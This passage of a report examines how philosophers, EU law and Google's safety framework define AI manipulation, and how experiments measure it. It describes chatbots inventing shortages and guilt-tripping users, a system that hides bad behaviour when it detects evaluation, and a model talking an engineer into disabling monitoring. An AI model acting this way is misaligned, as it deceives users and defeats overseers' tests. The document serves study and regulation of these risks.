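The third requirement is meant to keep AI systems from being paternalistic. Suppose developers instead used an objective standard, under which a statement is manipulative only if it leads people to believe what the evidence doesn't support or to do something bad. That standard would let a model hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people kept the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to do it. To distinguish such benign deception from the malign kind, somebody would have to decide what is rational and what is good. Tarsney argues that models would end up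 promoting the values of their developers or regulators where people disagree about this, and that paternalism is mostly unnecessary where they agree. He concludes only that we should not accept paternalism from AI systems for the foreseeable future, not that it is always wrong.

### A thousand customers

Suppose the electronics shop's chatbot, whose goal is to sell warranties, talks to 1,000 customers, and 480 of them buy one. An assessor then gives all 1,000 customers the warranty's terms, the laptop's repair record, competitors' prices, the true stock level and a few days to think. After that, 300 of them endorse buying the warranty.

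| | Would endorse buying | Would not endorse buying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 230 | 250 | 480 |
| Did not buy | 70 | 450 | 520 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The shop sold 180 more warranties than its customers would endorse. This net excess is the difference between the 250 people who bought against their better-informed judgement and the 70 who didn't buy but would have endorsed buying, which makes 320 mismatches in total. If both groups had contained 250 people, the net excess would have been zero despite 500 mismatches.

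The assessor can find the 320 mismatches only by questioning the same people twice. Giving the information to a separate group would show that about 300 in 1,000 endorse buying, which reveals the difference of 180 but not the mismatches. However, someone who has just paid for a warranty may defend the purchase, so some of the 250 might say they endorse it.

The table also doesn't show that the chatbot caused any of the mismatches, since people also make poor decisions about warranties without a chatbot. Tarsney's proposed measurement therefore has three parts: what people choose at baseline, what they choose after seeing the AI system's output, and what they endorse in semi-ideal conditions. For the baseline, the assessor could randomly assign another 1,000 customers to see the warranty on an ordinary web page without the chat. Suppose 400 buy it, including 180 who wouldn't endorse buying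 it, and 80 of the 600 who don't buy it would endorse buying it. That makes 260 mismatches, so the chat added about 60.

If the group without the chat had 340 mismatches, the chatbot would have reduced them by 20. By this measure, the conversation as a whole would not be manipulative, even if it included the lie that only three warranties were left. The lie itself could still be manipulative, but to check, the assessor would need another group who talked to the same chatbot without that sentence.

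We also can't tell from an increase of 60 how many people the chat harmed. It might have harmed 60 customers and helped nobody, or harmed 320 and helped 260 others, as with the two medical treatments. Random assignment can't distinguish these possibilities. Richens and colleagues describe ways to calculate an upper limit on harm when the causal model is unknown, and in this example the limit is 320.

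Tarsney estimates that properly evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. He considers such testing unrealistic at scale and would give part of the job to *defensive systems*, AI systems trained to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. An assessor who used one would rely on its prediction of what people would endorse.

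### Mistakes, failed attempts and helpful pressure

The patient whose model invents a side effect would presumably endorse taking his medicine if he knew the facts. The invention moves him away from that choice, so it is manipulative under Tarsney's definition, even though it is an accident under the explanation condition. The phrase "tends to" excludes only a different kind of accident, such as one reader misunderstanding an accurate leaflet.

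Tarsney could accept this result, because he is concerned with what AI systems do to people. But he also describes hallucination as a problem of capability, which should diminish as models improve, and manipulation as a problem of alignment, which could become more serious. A developer can't tell from a count of mismatches which of these problems a model has.

A definition that counts only harmful outcomes misses failed attempts, such as a scam message that the pensioner ignores. Tarsney's definition still covers the message if it tends to work on people like her. It wouldn't cover a threat so clumsy that it fools nobody, even though a user asked for the threat and the model agreed to write it. Under this definition, the same scam message also stops being manipulative once enough pensioners have heard about the scam that the message no longer tends to work on anyone.

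Manipulation can also benefit its target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target. Critics of nudges, for instance, don't usually withdraw their objections on hearing that a nudge makes people healthier. A definition that required outcome harm would exclude such cases, whereas one based on process harm could include them because process harm doesn't depend on the result.

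An endorsement test also has some trouble here. Suppose the smoker quits because the model falsely tells him he will be dead by Christmas. He would endorse quitting under semi-ideal conditions, so the lie moves his behaviour towards what he would endorse and isn't manipulative with respect to that choice. It is still deceptive about when he will die, because it moves that belief away from what he would endorse. Tarsney can therefore still object to the lie, and to the exaggerated benefits of exercise, as deception.

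Pressure that involves no false belief is a harder case for Tarsney. If a fitness chatbot nags a man every hour until he goes to the gym, and he would endorse going, the nagging is neither deceptive nor manipulative by his definitions. The chatbot would be imposing the man's own considered values on him, not its developer's, but he might still reasonably complain about the method.

### Klenk's injustice account

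One way to understand that complaint is through Klenk's distinction between *manipulative* behaviour, which is something an influencer does, and *manipulated* behaviour, which is what the target ends up doing, thinking or feeling. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant sense.

Klenk illustrates this with Othello. Suppose Othello's wife really had been unfaithful, as Iago led him to suspect. Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. If a bad dream had given him the same belief, his situation would be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. For Klenk, the difference is that Iago violated Othello's rights, whether or not the belief is false or bad for him.

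An injustice can occur without anyone intending it. Klenk cites the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, in which people are wronged as knowers. For example, before the idea of sexual harassment was widely understood, women who experienced it struggled to make sense of it or explain it to others, and no particular person had to be causing that difficulty. Technology can contribute to injustice in a similar way. If people are entitled to the truth and a recommender system makes them more likely to encounter falsehoods, then someone who comes to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged may be manipulated, even if the software cannot manipulate anyone.

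The account also covers people who endorse something because they were mistreated. Klenk discusses Vasanti, an Indian woman the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes, who after years in an abusive marriage thought abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. If she still thought so with full information and time to think, a chatbot that urged her to stay would not be moving her away from what she endorsed. Klenk can say that her acceptance is manipulated because the abuse explains it. Tarsney could reply that learning about the law, or how other women live, might well change her mind, and that someone should check before assuming it wouldn't.

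Klenk has to limit which injustices count. He borrows a case from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains only a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Her unjust captivity led to her passion, but nobody would call the passion manipulated. Klenk suggests that she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice, but he acknowledges that he hasn't fully worked out what makes an explanation relevant.

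An assessor would find the account difficult to use because it requires a theory of what people are entitled to, and two assessors with different theories would get different counts. If patients are entitled to accurate answers about their medicines, the invented side effect is an injustice and the patient's decision is manipulated, so the account again counts honest mistakes as manipulation. Klenk also applies the account to low road underpasses that keep some people from a public beach, but these seem to block people's way, not to manipulate them. He holds that all manipulated behaviour involves some injustice, however minor, even in flirting. This claim is hard to test because anyone who already considers a case manipulative can look for a smaller injustice until they find one.

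Klenk accepts that, on his view, people can be manipulated without there being a manipulator, so perhaps nobody is to blame. He thinks the people who invent and release a technology are still accountable for it, and that it matters more to ask who should prevent such injustices in future.

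## How EU law and company safety frameworks define manipulation

Legislators and AI developers have had to define manipulation while philosophers still disagree about what it is. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

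The ban applies to *providers*, which put AI systems on the market, and *deployers*, which use them professionally. The electronics shop, for example, is a deployer of its sales chatbot. Much of the ban's wording is vague, so the main guide to its meaning is the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. A court could still disagree with the guidelines because they are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

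### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
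- this causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The article combines several of the tests discussed so far. Subliminal techniques are covert by definition, an impaired ability to decide is close to what Wood calls subverted decision-making, and the last condition requires harm.

The European Commission considers a technique subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on them. Manipulative techniques often work this way too, but they don't have to. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that precede its articles) extends the ban to influence that people notice but can't control or resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify.

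On the European Commission's interpretation, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. This resembles Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but Tarsney asks whether the target would endorse the choice, whereas the AI Act compares it with the choice the person would otherwise have made.

The European Commission borrows from EU consumer law to judge whether a technique distorts behaviour. Regulators normally consider an average member of the group that the system targets, but they can consider a particular person if the system tailors its messages to individuals. They don't have to wait for the distortion to happen if there is enough evidence that the technique can cause it. Consumer law also doesn't require them to show that it would affect a minimum percentage of people. An experiment with volunteers would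 therefore be useful evidence, but no particular result would be conclusive.

True statements can also count as manipulation. The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information may be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A chatbot that recommends a loss-making investment fund by citing only its good years could fall under this principle.

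### How much harm is significant

The harm condition excludes far more cases than the others. If the shop's chatbot invents a shortage and a customer loses £60 on a useless warranty, the harm is probably not significant. The European Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But it adds that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case. If so, a chatbot that cheated a million customers out of £60 each might still fall outside the ban.

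EU consumer law already prohibits misleading commercial practices, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the EU's data protection and online platform laws also regulate manipulative practices. An assessor who finds no breach of Article 5 therefore hasn't shown that a chatbot's behaviour is legal, let alone that it isn't manipulative.

In the farewell example, one late night wouldn't be significant harm either. But the European Commission notes that psychological harm can build up over time. Its example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could contribute to suicidal behaviour. A regulator would have to consider the whole pattern of the chatbot's conversations with the woman, and the line about loneliness might be a small part of that.

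A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but it doesn't mention purposeful techniques. The European Commission gives scams aimed at older people as an example, so the message to the pensioner might fall under both bans. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, because anyone can experience it. A case against the companion chatbot would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), unless its user was vulnerable for one of the listed reasons.

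### Whether anyone has to intend it

"Purposefully" suggests that manipulation requires intent, but "the objective, or the effect" suggests that an effect alone is enough. A company could argue that a manipulative technique its chatbot learned in training can't be purposeful, since nobody chose it.

The European Commission rejects this argument. It takes purposefully manipulative techniques to be those that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The provider, the deployer and the system don't have to intend harm. The ban also covers systems that "manipulate individuals without any human intending them to do so". The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on how a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, and accepts that it can also learn them from human feedback. A system can learn deceptive techniques simply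 because they improve its performance.

The third condition doesn't require intent either. The European Commission says that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, as one of its "implicit objectives". If none of them has such an objective, the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies, whatever the provider wanted, if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities to push them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm.

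The Commission doesn't explain how to identify a system's implicit objectives. This hardly matters for the third condition, because a regulator can rely on the effect. But a manipulative technique must still be purposeful to satisfy the second condition, so someone has to decide what a system "objectively" aims at. Klenk's account of functions offers one way to do this, and tests of functional intent offer another.

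The Act does not make clear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones. The European Commission lists deceptive techniques separately, without the adverb, and describes them as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. On this reading, a regulator would not have to show that the shop's false claim about warranties was purposeful. The chatbot that asks a woman eight times whether she really wants to cancel her magazine says nothing false, so the regulator would have to show that its technique was purposefully manipulative, which is harder to prove.

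### Accidents and careful providers

The European Commission does not require human intent, but it does not consider a technique purposeful if the system's manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

The Commission doesn't define "incidental". Under its examples of learned manipulation, a system that copies tactics from its training data can be covered even if nobody rewarded it for influencing people. The companion chatbot's line about loneliness could therefore be covered even if the chatbot learned it from novels. But a provider could argue that any tactic it neither designed nor rewarded was incidental, and the guidelines give regulators little basis for rejecting that argument. Regulators would have a clearer test if they adopted the explanation condition.

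The exception for incidental behaviour also depends on what the provider did to prevent harm. A company that tested its chatbot and installed filters can rely on the exception, but one that did neither can't, even if their chatbots send identical messages. A definition based on Baron's notion of recklessness has the same drawback for an assessor.

The European Commission treats hallucinations similarly. It says that a system that incidentally presents false information may not count as using deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has told users about its limitations and built in safeguards. This applies less readily to systems intended for sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. The patient who reads about an invented side effect might therefore have a stronger case if he was using a medical chatbot than if he was using a general-purpose one that warned him it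 could be wrong, even though his false belief would be the same.

### Manipulation that a user orders

The EU AI Act imposes no duties on people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission says that criminal activity is never purely personal, so a fraudster who has a model write scam messages to a pensioner is a deployer and isn't covered by this exception.

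The European Commission's guidelines also say that providers must not market AI systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. Providers should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable harmful behaviour and misuse. "Behave" covers a chatbot that uses pressure tactics unprompted, and "be directly used" covers one that writes scams on request. The guidelines thus make providers responsible for both kinds of manipulation without needing a separate definition for each.

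The Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, so a developer can instruct a model to try manipulative tactics and see how well they work. This exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission also describes a system that learns to detect when someone is evaluating it, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission classes this as a deceptive technique, which the Act may prohibit if significant harm is reasonably likely.

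### The 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 in July 2026. It left the ban on manipulation unchanged and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

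The new bans deal with intent more clearly than Article 5(1)(a) because they have separate tests for providers and deployers. Under the European Union's regulation, a provider breaks the rules if it intends its system to generate such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using the system *for the purpose* of generating the material, so a deployer that produces it by accident is not liable.

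Nobody has applied this model to manipulation, but it would fit fairly well. The purpose test would cover the fraudster and a shop that told its chatbot to lie. The test of foreseeable and reproducible outcomes would cover a developer whose model invents deadlines whenever someone gives it a sales target. An assessor can check reproducibility by running the same conversation many times, which is easier than working out what a system objectively aims at. But reproducibility alone wouldn't exclude errors, because a model can hallucinate the same side effect every time.

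### A stricter reading of "purposefully"

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed definitions for the Act's key terms before the EU had settled the wording. It responded to the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which already contained the phrase "purposefully manipulative" and referred to a system's objective or, alternatively, its effect.

Franklin and colleagues interpret "purposefully" manipulative techniques as those that meet all three of Carroll and colleagues' criteria: incentive, intent and covertness. They use Ashton's four conditions to test for intent. They want "purposefully" to separate systematic manipulation from behaviour that is manipulative only by chance.

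This gives "purposefully" a more definite meaning than the Commission does, and much of it is testable, but it covers fewer cases. The companion chatbot's line would not meet the incentive criterion if it came only from novels, or the covertness criterion if the woman recognised it as a guilt trip. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that people can notice guilt trips, and conclude that covertness is a good proxy that sometimes fails. A developer could use this gap in coverage as a defence.

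Franklin and colleagues also wanted to broaden the ban. The draft referred only to distorted *behaviour*, and they proposed adding preferences. A recommender might change what someone likes and so lead them to do something harmful much later, when it would be hard to connect the two. The final text still refers only to behaviour. The Commission's guidelines mention effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but a regulator would have to link these effects to a decision and to significant harm.

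Franklin and colleagues also define an informed decision as one that involves comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence and an absence of manipulation. The last element makes the definition circular when the Act relies on it. The Act uses impaired decisions to identify prohibited manipulation, so showing that a decision was impaired can't depend on first showing that there was manipulation. The other three elements avoid this problem.

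### Imputing intent to people

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) begins with harm that builds up slowly. Its main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He had become extremely anxious about the climate, and the chatbot repeatedly reinforced his despair. According to his widow, he would still be alive without those conversations. The "danger of mirrors" in the paper's subtitle is that a chatbot gains users' trust by reflecting their emotions and reasoning back at them. Telling people they are talking to a machine doesn't prevent this, since they can become attached to it anyway.

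As courts have been reluctant to treat AI systems as agents, Krook looks for intent in the people around the system. He suggests that a court could impute it from several sources:

- *The designer or the product.* The companion app Replika's description in an app store promised that users could form "an actual emotional connection". If the developers built the app to do this, then emotional attachment is an intended result.
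- *Indirect intent.* Jeremy Bentham described a hunter who shoots at a deer, knowing that he is also likely to hit the king. Similarly, a designer who wants to give users an artificial friend, and knows that this will probably keep them on the app for hours, indirectly intends to keep them there.
- *The user.* Someone who uses a chatbot to commit a crime may supply the intent, as a murderer does with a hammer.
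- *Foreseeable effects.* A court could hold a designer responsible for results that the designer should have foreseen, as it does in cases of negligence.

Krook thinks that the AI Act relies on the last of these, since it treats a foreseeable outcome as an intended one, and he calls this reasoning circular. He bases this partly on a recital from the Parliament's draft. The Commission also uses foreseeability in its guidelines, but to help establish whether a company is responsible for likely harm. It doesn't need to treat the harm as intended, because it says that intent isn't necessary.

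The two readings differ most over a case like Eliza. Krook calls it "an exceptionally high bar" to show that the chatbot manipulated the man *purposefully*. The company presumably wanted an engaging product, and his death didn't serve even the indirect aim of holding his attention. On the Commission's reading, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique with a plausible causal link to his death, but not that anyone wanted him to die. Krook expects causation to be hard to prove because the man was already in despair and the conversations were partly abstract and religious.

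Imputed intent is more useful for deciding who is liable than for deciding which replies are manipulative. If Replika's designers indirectly intend to hold users' attention, that intent applies to everything the app says, including its jokes. An assessor would still need another test to distinguish jokes from guilt trips. Krook points out that a conversation alone may not reveal the user's intent, and that courts would probably need other evidence, such as whether the user had planned the crime beforehand. This is less of a problem when the assessor plays the user in a test, because they know what they asked for and why.

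### Leaving intent out

*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) proposes an "intention-agnostic" definition of AI manipulation as the subtle and covert influence that AI systems exert on users' thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the users' full awareness. The influence must come mainly from interaction with the system. It works in ways such as exploiting users' biases or adapting to their emotions. It tends to build up over repeated conversations and can reach many people at once.

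Cheong leaves out intent because data providers, developers and the businesses that run an AI system all shape its behaviour, so it can influence people in ways that none of them intended. In one experiment that Cheong cites, more than 1,500 people wrote about the effects of social media on society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and this affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. The researchers chose that bias, but a commercial writing assistant could have a similar one because of its training data, and its influence on users would be much the same.

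However, this definition doesn't require harm and has nothing like the explanation condition, so it might include the alphabetical list of hotels. It also relies on covertness, so it would probably exclude a guilt trip that the user sees through.

The instructed scam falls outside it for another reason. Cheong considers only a system's influence on the person using it, and expressly sets aside malicious actors who use AI-generated content to deceive others. The pensioner isn't using the model, so the message to her doesn't count. Removing intent from a definition therefore isn't enough to cover directed manipulation. The definition also has to include targets who never talk to the model.

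### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Some developers publish safety frameworks that explain which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) treats harmful manipulation as a form of *misuse*. Google defines misuse risks as those of "threat actors" using the critical capabilities of its released or stolen models to cause harm. This group also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyber attacks. The framework puts *misalignment*, the risk that a model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want, in a separate group with the use of AI to speed up AI research.

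For each risk, Google sets a "critical capability level" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, so that one could reasonably expect additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially, because research on severe risks from manipulation is at an early stage.

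The level's wording does not require a user to have ordered the manipulation, so a model that changed people's beliefs on its own initiative could also reach it. But Google classifies the level as misuse, and a comparison with its threshold for misalignment shows that this classification affects what the company examines next.

| | Harmful manipulation | Stealth and situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
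| Group | Misuse | AI research and misalignment |
| What the model can do | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour | Understand its situation and get around basic oversight |
| What could result | Severe harm on a large scale | The model significantly undermines human control |
| What reviewers may consider | How well safeguards resist misuse, how often people attempt it | Also the model's own propensities |

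The last row matters most for unprompted manipulation. Before releasing a model that has reached a misuse threshold, Google may consider how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and how often people try to misuse such models. Google lists a model's propensity for harmful behaviour as a factor for misalignment but not for misuse. Both lists are only examples, so reviewers could consider propensity in either case.

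Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 requests to write scam messages. Operators also use it in a million sales conversations without telling it to manipulate anyone, and it invents a deadline in 2% of them. A review that measured only resistance to misuse would find the 10 scam messages but miss the 20,000 false deadlines, because it wouldn't test how the model behaves when nobody asks it to manipulate. Google could still be right to give scams priority, since each one may do much more damage than a false deadline.

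The part of the framework on misalignment would catch only some of these cases. It doesn't mention manipulation, and its threshold concerns models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. A model that talked an engineer into switching off a monitoring system would clearly be a concern. But a model that makes customers feel guilty or invents a shortage of warranties isn't escaping anyone's control, and it can do these things without stealth or situational awareness.

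Google has also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It has set these for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation, though it says it may add others. A model that frequently manipulates people in minor ways therefore currently reaches no threshold.

Google may still address such behaviour outside the framework, which deals only with significant and severe risks. Google says its other safety practices cover the rest. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also measured how often a model manipulates people when its instructions give it only a goal. Google could use such results in the framework without a new definition of harmful manipulation. It could add the model's propensity to manipulate to the factors it considers under misuse, or set a tracked level for manipulation that applies regardless of who, if anyone, asked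 for it.

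## Experiments that measure manipulation with and without instructions

Google's framework treats manipulation as misuse, so it mainly concerns models that somebody has told to manipulate people. To find out what models do without being told to manipulate, testers have to vary the instructions. The electronics shop's chatbot can illustrate the three basic conditions.

In an experiment with instructions, the tester tells the chatbot to sell warranties by making customers feel guilty or hurried. This shows whether the chatbot complies and how persuasive it is when it does, but not what it would do for a shop that never asked for such tactics.

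In the second, goal-only prompting, the tester tells the chatbot to sell as many warranties as possible but doesn't tell it how. If the chatbot then invents a shortage, it lies without having been told to. But the sales target may still have led to the lie, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot with nothing to sell would behave.

In the third condition, the tester gives the chatbot no persuasive goal, for instance by asking it to help customers decide for themselves. Any manipulation must then come from its training or from something in the conversation. This condition also helps check how manipulation is counted, because a high score means either that the chatbot manipulates without being told to or that the method is flagging harmless replies.

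In each condition, testers can measure *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and *efficacy*, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change afterwards. Experiments at Google DeepMind give some reason to doubt that higher propensity goes with higher efficacy. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) suggests, by contrast, that a system with good communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

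### The DeepMind experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine DeepMind experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting British police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements. About a third then read a set of cards, while the rest discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns. Afterwards, they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The team explained at the end that the petitions and charities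 were fictitious.

The model always had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against facial recognition. In the *explicit steering* condition, the team also told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the *non-explicit steering* condition, a form of goal-only prompting, the team didn't mention cues and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

In the control condition, participants read the cards, which also favoured one side. The experiments therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how much the model influences people who have balanced information.

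A second language model checked every reply in the policy experiments for the eight manipulative cues described earlier, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model that wrote the replies was told to use the cues, and in 8.8% when that model was given only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

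People's views changed much less between these two conditions. The next table covers participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards, and gives the share who switched sides.

| Domain | Model told to use cues | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy and finance, the small differences between the first two columns could easily be due to chance. The team measured four outcomes in each domain: whether people switched sides, became more convinced of a view they already held, took a step such as signing a petition, and committed money. Only three of the twelve comparisons between the two ways of instructing the model showed a clear difference, all in favour of the model ordered to manipulate. None of the three was in public policy, the only domain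 where the team had counted cues. There, the model used cues more than three times as often when ordered to manipulate, but it was not clearly more persuasive.

The health results are odd because the model with only a goal did no better than the cards, and was clearly worse at strengthening views that people already held. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other topics. The team suspects that the model's safety training made it rely too heavily on the information in its instructions. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. An assessor therefore can't conclude from these results that chatbots are harmless when they give health advice. Participants in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

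### What the cue count leaves out

The DeepMind team defines manipulation as "deliberately" undermining someone's capacity to reason, but its judge doesn't check whether the model acted deliberately. A reply counts if it contains a cue, whether the model chose the cue to win the argument or repeated a phrase it had learned from newspaper columns. The 8.8% figure therefore measures manipulation under an intent-free definition. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, describes propensity as how often the model "even tries" to use manipulative tactics, although nobody tested whether it was trying.

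The judge's accuracy is a more practical concern. To validate it, the team collected 5,401 crowd-worker labels on 499 replies, plus labels from experts and its own researchers. The judge did very well on clear examples and poorly on borderline ones. In the borderline set, human labellers found no cue in about three in ten of the replies it flagged. This set contained no obviously innocent replies, so the error rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower. But false alarms could make up a larger share of the 8.8% figure than of the 30.3% figure.

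In a further test, another language model played the participants. Because no real people were involved, the team could add a version in which the model had no persuasive goal and was told to help the participant reach a decision. The judge found cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a persuasive goal, and 1.9% when it had neither. Even if every cue in the last group was a false alarm, that rate is too low to explain the 22.3%, so a hidden goal alone seems to make the model use far more cues. The first two rates are more than double those with real participants, so the 1.9% may also be too high for real conversations.

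The goal-only figure may be too high for many real chatbots, which, unlike the model tested, have no hidden goal to push one side. It may be too low for others, because the model was instructed not to deceive anyone, and a shop that wants to sell warranties may not think to add that instruction.

The experiments also tested only what the model said to the person talking to it, not content that someone asks a model to write to influence others. Neither figure therefore applies to the scam message to the pensioner. A model might refuse to write such a message more or less often than it refuses to argue unfairly about facial recognition.

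### Why more cues may not persuade more people

The DeepMind team also checked whether particular cues correlated with changes of mind. Participants were somewhat more likely to move toward the model's position when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on people's sources of information, but less likely to do so when it appealed to fear or guilt.

Perhaps the appeals to guilt failed because people resent them, or perhaps the model turned to guilt only when a participant was already resisting. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the cues at random. The team also looked at many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the likelihood that some would seem related by chance.

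The model could also persuade people by ordinary means. In a conversation, it can answer a participant's actual objection, which a card can't do. If most of its influence came from that, adding a guilt trip to every third reply would make little difference. The team wants testers to measure efficacy separately from propensity. An assessor who looked only at changed minds would rate the two policy conditions about equally bad, even though one is more than three times worse when judged only by cues.

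### Allowing for how often each condition occurs

Even if a model often manipulates when ordered to, those replies may be a minority of the manipulative replies people receive. In an invented example, 2 of every 100 replies a model writes come from conversations in which someone has ordered manipulation, and 10 come from conversations in which an operator has set only a persuasive goal. At the DeepMind rates for real participants, the first group would contain about 0.6 replies with a cue (2 × 0.303) and the second about 0.9 (10 × 0.088).

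Goal-only use would therefore produce more manipulative replies than ordered manipulation, despite its much lower rate. The same is true whenever goal-only use is more than about 3.4 times as common. At the 1.9% rate from the test with simulated participants, the remaining 88 replies would include about 1.7 with a cue, more than the other two groups combined, although some of those might be the judge's mistakes.

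The calculation treats all cues as equally serious, which they aren't. But a developer who tests only the first condition would have no estimate for most of its model's conversations.

### Six models in six tasks

The DeepMind experiments used one model in one kind of conversation. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran 13,590 scenarios with six models: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their technical notes give the addresses of older models for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, so those two labels may be wrong. They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. They credit this definition to the DeepMind team but omit the word "deliberately" from it. They treat manipulation as a property of a model's outputs and make no claims about the model's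 intentions.

No human beings took part. The models dealt with other models, a scripted buyer or an inbox, and fixed rules scored what they did.

| Task | What the model does | What counts as manipulation | Strongest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | States how much it values tokens it must share | Overstating the value by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Argues the false side before three jurors | Moving the jurors' average belief by 10 points | Difficulty |
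| Village commons | Decides how much to pay into a shared fund | Holding tokens back | Framing |
| Sales | Answers a buyer's five questions | Giving false or misleading answers | Difficulty |
| Committee | Rates candidates, including one it is secretly linked to | Favouring that candidate in private ratings | Difficulty |
| Inbox triage | Sorts 20 emails for a manager | Burying important messages on one topic | Framing |

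Zaman and colleagues varied three things in every task. *Framing* is what the instructions say about honesty. The prohibitive version forbids misrepresentation, the permissive one allows it, and the minimal one adds nothing to the rules of the task. A pro-social version and a selfish one fall in between. *Incentive* is the reward for success. In the bargaining task it was instead a penalty for lying, which at its highest level exceeded anything a lie could gain. *Difficulty* is how much the model needs manipulation to succeed. A seller with a good product can describe it accurately, but honest answers about a car with serious defects will probably lose the sale.

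They then ranked the six models in each of the first five tasks by how much each one manipulated under permissive framing. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two tasks put the models in the same order, and −1 would mean the order was reversed. The average correlation over the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, so a model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another. For example, the model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least as a seller.

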